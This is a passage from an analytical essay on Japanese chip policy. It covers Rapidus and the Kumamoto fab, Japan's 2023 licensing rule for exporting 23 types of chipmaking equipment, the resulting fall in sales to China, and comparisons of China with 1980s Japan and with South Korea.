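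JEITA's May 2026 paper is even more positive. It recalls that people used to mock Japanese chip policy as too slow, too small and pie in the sky, and says its speed now surprises the world. JEITA has an interest in praising the policy, since companies on the task force that wrote the paper, including Kioxia, Micron and Renesas, receive subsidies. The paper also came out before the reports of trouble with Rapidus's memory cells.

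Akabane supports the Kumamoto project but doubts that Rapidus does much for economic security. Kumamoto connects Japanese suppliers of equipment and materials with Japanese car and electronics makers. Rapidus would buy its most important machines from ASML in the Netherlands and probably sell most of its chips in the United States, where it opened a marketing subsidiary in 2024. Japan has almost no industry that uses 2 nm chips. Akabane concludes that Rapidus would give companies such as Apple and Nvidia another supplier but do little for Japan's own supply.

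Suzuki and Akabane disagree partly because they judge Rapidus by different standards. In 2020 the LDP set two goals for economic security: "strategic autonomy", the ability to keep the economy running under outside pressure, and "strategic indispensability", making other countries need Japan. Akabane treats both Rapidus and the Kumamoto project as attempts at autonomy. Suzuki sees Kumamoto that way, but thinks Rapidus could make Japan essential to the world market because so few companies can make AI chips. By his standard, having American customers does not count against Rapidus.

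However, Suzuki's argument depends on Rapidus succeeding with AI chips, which it has just postponed. Even if Rapidus makes them, customers could still go to TSMC. According to the Global Times's account of a Nikkei report, the chip analyst Oyama, who heads the consultancy Grossberg, describes Japan's ambition more modestly, as offering the world an alternative to TSMC.

Akabane also cites an objection that weakens his case for Kumamoto. Yunokami argues that Taiwan would still handle steps before and after manufacturing, such as making the masks that carry the circuit pattern and assembling the finished chips. A crisis around Taiwan could therefore stop Kumamoto's customers from getting their chips even if the factory kept running. The problem extends beyond Kumamoto, since JEITA says Japanese chipmakers also do most of their assembly elsewhere in Asia. It points to a Japanese research association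 that is trying to automate this work.

Other critics think Rapidus is trying to do too much at once. Choi, whom Akabane cites, calls it reckless to start with the most advanced technology and doubts that a company specialising in it can match TSMC's economies of scale. TSMC also makes older chips, so it can earn money from several generations. IBM's help is the best answer to the charge of recklessness, and the working transistors suggest that it has helped somewhat, though the trouble with the memory cells suggests that Choi had reason to worry.

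Despite its focus on 2 nm, Japan also funds older chips. By September 2025, METI had approved up to ¥426 billion for these chips and for equipment, materials and raw materials, including ¥129 billion for power chips at Rohm and Toshiba. Rapidus alone has received more than six times as much. METI said in December 2025 that demand for microcontrollers, power chips and other older types would keep growing, that they mattered for economic security, and that Japanese makers might need to merge.

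Suzuki worries mainly about funding and staff. He warned that Japan risked "reliving past failures" if Rapidus could not keep paying for new investment. The government has since bought shares in the company, which helps for now but doesn't show that the business can support itself. JEITA puts the shortage of chip workers at more than 43,000 over ten years. Universities are expanding their courses, and METI pays for engineers to spend up to two years designing chips at the American company Tenstorrent. One trainee had been interested in Rapidus but knew that Japan had few users for such advanced chips.

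That is also the closest parallel with the past. Nakaya thought Japanese companies lost ground in the 2000s partly because they were good at making chips but let individual customers decide what to make. As a foundry, Rapidus is supposed to leave design to its customers. But it plans to make small batches quickly rather than compete on volume, so it needs many customers or very profitable ones. Akabane cites two other critics, Koyanagi and Osanai, who complain that Rapidus hasn't made clear who those customers are.

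Akabane suggests Rapidus could specialise in chips for self-driving cars, since Japan still has a strong car industry. The December delay may push it in that direction, because it now plans to make standard chips first, for uses such as cars and robots. Toyota and Denso already own shares in Rapidus, but in July it still had no customer committed to buying in volume.

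## Now that Japan restricts chip tools, does it see its own past in China?

Unlike Rapidus, Japan's makers of chipmaking equipment are not short of customers, and many of their biggest are Chinese. Japan, once the target of American chip policy, now takes part in it, and since July 2023 these companies have needed METI's permission to sell China their most advanced machines.

### How the export rule works

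On 7 October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Suzuki Tomoya of the NLI Research Institute writes in *分断を深める半導体産業* (2024) that the rules banned exports of tools needed for logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, barred Americans from helping to make such chips in China, and covered civilian as well as military production. Washington then asked Japan and the Netherlands to join, so that Chinese companies could not buy similar machines there.

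METI issued its own rule on 23 May 2023, requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment from 23 July. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that informs companies about export controls, summarises the draft rule in *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023).

| Manufacturing step | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition (adding thin layers) | 11 | Machines that lay down ruthenium wiring |
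| Lithography (projecting the pattern) | 4 | Coating machines for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography |
| Cleaning | 3 | Machines that remove impurities in a vacuum |
| Etching (removing material) | 3 | Machines that cut the newest three-dimensional structures |
| Annealing (heat treatment) | 1 | Machines that close gaps inside thin films |
| Inspection | 1 | Machines that check EUV masks |

The rule defines each type of equipment by a particular technology or by performance above a set threshold, as CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* explains. The rule doesn't cover most older machines. Companies also need permission to pass on the technology for designing or making the listed equipment.

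The rule applies to exports to every country, but the type of licence depends on the destination. For 42 countries and regions, exporters can get a bulk licence that covers many shipments. These are Taiwan, Singapore and all members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, except Russia and Japan itself. For about 160 other countries, including China, exporters need individual licences. For these, METI checks whether the buyer might use the machine for military purposes and approves the export if it finds no such risk.

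Nishimura Yasutoshi, then METI minister, presented the plan on 31 March 2023. According to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023), he said "we do not have any particular country in mind" and denied that Japan was following the United States. The Dutch government had also avoided naming China when it announced its controls that month, according to the BBC's *US-China chip war*.

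The content of the rules gave Nishimura's claim some support. According to CISTEC, ten of the eleven deposition types on Japan's list were missing from the matching entry on the US list. The United States also restricted tools based on what the buyer would make with them, while Japan restricted only specific listed machines.

His account of the motive is less convincing. Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) reported that Japan had aligned itself with Washington and had exports to China in mind. CISTEC welcomed the rule as a first step in the cooperation among like-minded countries that a METI advisory committee had recommended in 2021. It told the ministry that it was therefore somewhat puzzled by the official explanation.

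METI revised the rule in September 2024, changing the thresholds for seven of the 23 types. It cited other countries' latest controls and the need for a level playing field, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Japan was not aligning its controls with any other country's. METI added more items in May 2025.

### Why Japan went along

Japan said it restricted chip tools to keep advanced chips out of weapons and to meet its responsibilities as a country that owns the technology. Suzuki Kazuto of the University of Tokyo put more weight on the alliance in the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Why the semiconductor competition between the U.S. and China is significant*, written in early 2023 just as reports of a deal came out. He thought Washington was testing Japan and the Netherlands as allies by making them choose between their economic interests and American strategy.

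He also explained why Washington cared so much about chips. The United States relied heavily on China for batteries, drug ingredients and rare earths, but not for semiconductors. China was behind in chip design, manufacturing and equipment. Washington wanted to keep it behind, because AI and quantum technology need advanced chips and may decide future military superiority.

Such controls can also change the policy of a third country, as Takayama Yoshiaki of the Japan Institute of International Affairs described in *Semiconductor Supply Chains in the Era of Great Power Competition* (2021). In May 2020 Washington cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology, and Britain then dropped the company from its 5G network. Japan has its own chokepoints in equipment and materials, but each time a government uses one, buyers have more reason to look for another supplier.

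### What the controls have cost

At the 2023 press conference, a reporter said China bought around 30% of Japan's equipment exports. Nishimura replied that he expected little overall effect on Japanese companies, and at first he was right. In the second quarter of 2024, a year after the rule took effect, China accounted for half of Tokyo Electron's sales.

Suzuki Tomoya thinks earlier controls helped sales. Japan's equipment exports to China jumped around 2018, when Washington became stricter, and kept rising, reportedly because Chinese companies were stocking up while they could. He saw a contradiction between these exports and Japan's closer cooperation with its allies. He also calculated how much Japan had to lose. In 2020, final demand in China accounted for 9.6% of the output of Japan's machinery industry, which includes chip tools, compared with 6.0% in Europe and 2.4% in the United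 States.

In the year to March 2026, Japan's five largest chip-equipment makers sold ¥1.47 trillion of equipment in China, 12% less than the year before and the first drop on record, according to Qi (2026), in *历史首次，日本五大芯片制造设备制造商对华销售额下降10%*, a Chinese summary of a Nikkei Asia report. Wang (2026) also reports a 12% drop in *China's chip-equipment push starts to weigh on Japanese suppliers*. Combined sales in China fell almost 20% for Tokyo Electron, Screen and Kokusai Electric, which make machines for forming circuits on wafers, but rose about 20% for Advantest, which makes chip testers.

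China's equipment market held steady at about $49 billion in 2024 and 2025, so foreign companies were losing sales to Chinese ones. Chinese suppliers' share of spending on wafer-processing machines rose from 10% in 2021 to 21% in 2025. In etching it rose from 10% to 37%, and in cleaning from 23% to 30%, according to the technology site of China's ifeng. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, gives a higher overall share of 35% for 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier. The two series probably measure different things, but both are rising quickly.

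US-led restrictions hastened the growth of China's toolmakers, according to industry insiders in Yicai Global's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say*, and dozens of companies now sell much the same machines. But the growth began earlier. In *中国製造 2025・半導体の潜在力を考える* (2019), Eto Susumu of the Nakasone Peace Institute, a Tokyo think tank, mentioned that Chinese etching machines were on sale in Taiwan and Japan. It is also hard to say how much Japan's own rule contributed, because the American rules came first and went further.

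Tokyo Electron's president, Kawai Toshiki, says the company's strengths are unchanged, but Okamoto Jun, a consultant at KPMG, expects foreign companies to keep losing market share in China. For now, the AI boom more than makes up for the loss. Tokyo Electron forecasts that its operating profit will grow by almost 90% this fiscal year (Chiang, *TEL sees 90% profit surge as AI chip demand stays strong*, 2026). Japan's exports of finished chips to China rose by nearly 48% in 2025, while its equipment exports fell (China Economic Review, *Japan's chip exports to China rise in 2025 despite geopolitics*, 2026).

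Suzuki Tomoya saw China's August 2023 controls on chip materials such as gallium as a response to Japan and the Netherlands joining US chip restrictions on China. He thought China held back because it depended too much on foreign technology to respond in kind.

China has been less restrained in 2026. In June it put 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list and another 20 on a watchlist (Hsiao, 2026, *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*). In September it began to demand deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical used to put thin films on chips. Its official complaint is dumping, which American companies also accused Japan of in 1985. However, ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026) connects these measures with a quarrel over Taiwan that began in November 2025, when Prime Minister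 Takaichi Sanae suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China attacked the island.

### Is China the new Japan?

Hagiuda Koichi, Nishimura's predecessor, remarked on Japan's change of sides when he announced chip cooperation with the United States in May 2022. He spoke of a "strange fate" in joining hands with Washington, according to Jeong's *"The Strange Fate" Japan's True Intentions in US-Semiconductor Cooperation*. He said American pressure and later missteps had led to Japan's decline, and that Japan had failed in its ambition to dominate the world with Hinomaru semiconductors. The Japanese business daily Nikkei concluded more bluntly that the United States could work with Japan because Japan's chip industry was no longer a threat.

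Hagiuda was talking about Japan and the United States, but Inoue Hiroki, a researcher at the Japan Society for the Promotion of Machine Industry, compared Japan with China directly in a late 2020 presentation, *半導体をめぐる米中対立と日本*. He thought the decisive difference was timing. When the United States tried to rein in Japan, Japan had already succeeded in equipment as well as memory and was exporting more than it imported. China was still a large net importer, and Washington was trying to stop it before its chip industry had fully formed. Inoue called this "pre-Sputnik" because Washington was acting before a shock like the one the Soviet satellite gave the United States in 1957.

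Inoue did see one similarity. He thought the American military, companies and universities were about as serious about China as they had been about the "Japan problem" of the late 1980s, which they had taken much more seriously than most Japanese realised. He also worried that Japan could be a target again. A bill before Congress called for a survey of the chip supply chain that would include foreign companies, and he wondered whether Washington would once more demand each company's production costs and customer lists.

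Paul Nadeau, an American who was a visiting fellow at the Institute of Geoeconomics in Tokyo, reached a similar view in a 2023 essay for the institute, *Looking back 20 years to learn lessons from the U.S.-Japan chip war*. While looking for Chris Miller's new book *Chip War* in a library, he had found a 1989 book about Japan with the same title. In both periods, Americans feared that a foreign rival was overtaking them by unfair means. They accused Japan of dumping and closing its market, and now accuse China of subsidies, forced technology transfer and espionage.

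But Japan was a treaty ally, and America's military rival was the Soviet Union. China openly links its chip industry to its military modernisation. Nadeau thinks this is why Washington now wants to hold China back, not just stay ahead of it.

Nadeau says Americans worried about relying on foreign technology for defence both with Japan in the 1980s and with China today, but this describes the 1980s better. If Suzuki Kazuto is right that the United States does not need Chinese chips, Americans today mainly fear what China could do with advanced chips of its own.

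American demands have changed accordingly. In the 1980s, Washington wanted Japan to charge more for its chips and buy more American ones. The price floors may even have raised Japanese companies' profits. Since 2022, Washington has stopped its own companies from selling to China, which reduces their revenue and leaves more of the Chinese market to Chinese competitors. Because this pressure works differently, Japan's decline after American pressure doesn't by itself mean that China will decline too.

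China also has more means of resisting than Japan had in 1986. After China tightened its rare earth controls in April and October 2025, Washington allowed conditional exports of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, and China suspended the stricter controls for a year. Tagami Eiki, a visiting fellow with a long career at a Japanese trading house, describes this exchange in the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Semiconductor chokepoints define U.S.-China rivalry* (May 2026). China then reportedly limited the imported chips to applications under government control to avoid depending on them.

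In 2019 Eto said he had the impression that China had studied the US–Japan dispute and was trying to avoid the same mistakes, but he gave little evidence. He makes a stronger argument that China's home market is its great advantage. Chinese chipmakers can learn by supplying a country of 1.4 billion people with chips for social insurance cards, surveillance cameras and phones. Many of these products don't need the newest chips, and chipmakers can also sell lower-grade chips that a smaller market might not absorb. People in China bought about 28 million cars in 2018, compared with 17 million in the United States, so local carmakers could give Chinese chipmakers a chance to prove their products.

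Japan had a substantial home market too, where American companies sold little. But its electronics companies wanted to sell televisions and computers in the United States, so the 1987 tariffs gave Washington leverage over them. Japan later lacked digital businesses that needed advanced chips, according to METI, whereas China has many.

### Behind in chips, close in AI

Japan led the world in DRAM when Washington intervened, whereas China is still well behind in advanced logic chips. In 2019 China made only 15.7% of the chips it used, Inoue noted, against official targets of 40% for 2020 and 70% for 2025. By 2023 Chinese companies had reportedly begun mass production at 7 nm without EUV machines, and in December 2025 China was reported to have built a prototype EUV machine, according to Tagami. Huawei's and Cambricon's AI chips still lag behind Nvidia's H200, and Nvidia's newer B300 is more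 than twice as powerful as the H200.

In advanced logic chips, China resembles today's Japan more than the Japan of 1988. Both countries are spending public money to catch up at the newest nodes, but Japan's Rapidus can license technology from IBM and buy EUV machines from ASML. If METI is right that closed national projects held Japan back, China has a similar handicap, which foreign governments have partly imposed. That handicap may be limited, though, since Eto reports that about 80% of Chinese students abroad now return home, up from 15% fifteen years earlier, and that some bring experience from American chip and equipment companies.

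Japanese writers judge China's AI more favourably than its chips. In 2019 Eto already saw China competing with the United States for the lead in AI patents, and he noted that the American chip company Xilinx had bought the Chinese AI start-up DeePhi. Suzuki Kazuto and Tagami treat AI mainly as the reason advanced chips matter so much, and neither estimates how far a chip shortage would set back Chinese AI. The parallel with 1980s Japan therefore helps explain how a chip industry copes with American pressure, but it is little help in predicting who will lead in AI.

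### Or the new South Korea?

Another Japanese comparison likens China to the newcomers that overtook Japan. METI's 2021 list of causes grouped China with South Korea and Taiwan as places that subsidised chip factories for years while Japanese companies cut investment. On this view, Japan is again an established producer whose position is at risk.

Eto writes that China's first national chip fund, set up in 2014, had 139 billion yuan (about ¥2 trillion), and that local governments added funds of their own. Japanese companies also helped, as they had helped Samsung. An NEC joint venture began making DRAM in China in 1999. Chinese companies later recruited engineers who had lost their jobs as the Japanese and Taiwanese industries shrank, and bought used machines from abroad around the time of the 2008 financial crisis. Eto adds that subsidised Chinese companies already led the world in solar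 panels, which require some of the same skills as chips.

The parallel is imperfect, because Samsung could buy the best foreign equipment and China often can't. That makes it harder for China to catch up, but it also makes China more dangerous to Japan. Samsung took business from Japanese chipmakers but still needed machines from Japanese toolmakers, while China is trying to replace both. Takayama wrote that when countries move up a supply chain in this way, a supplier's largest customer can become its largest competitor.

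Eto recalls that Japan imported its chipmaking equipment from the United States until its own suppliers became world leaders by working for demanding Japanese chipmakers. He warned in 2019 that Chinese toolmakers could follow the same path and that American pressure might bring them into the market sooner. The rise of Chinese etching machines from 10% to 37% of China's market suggests he was right to worry. He advised Japan to make sure nobody could replace its equipment and materials. Export controls make that harder, since they give even satisfied Chinese customers a reason to try a local supplier.
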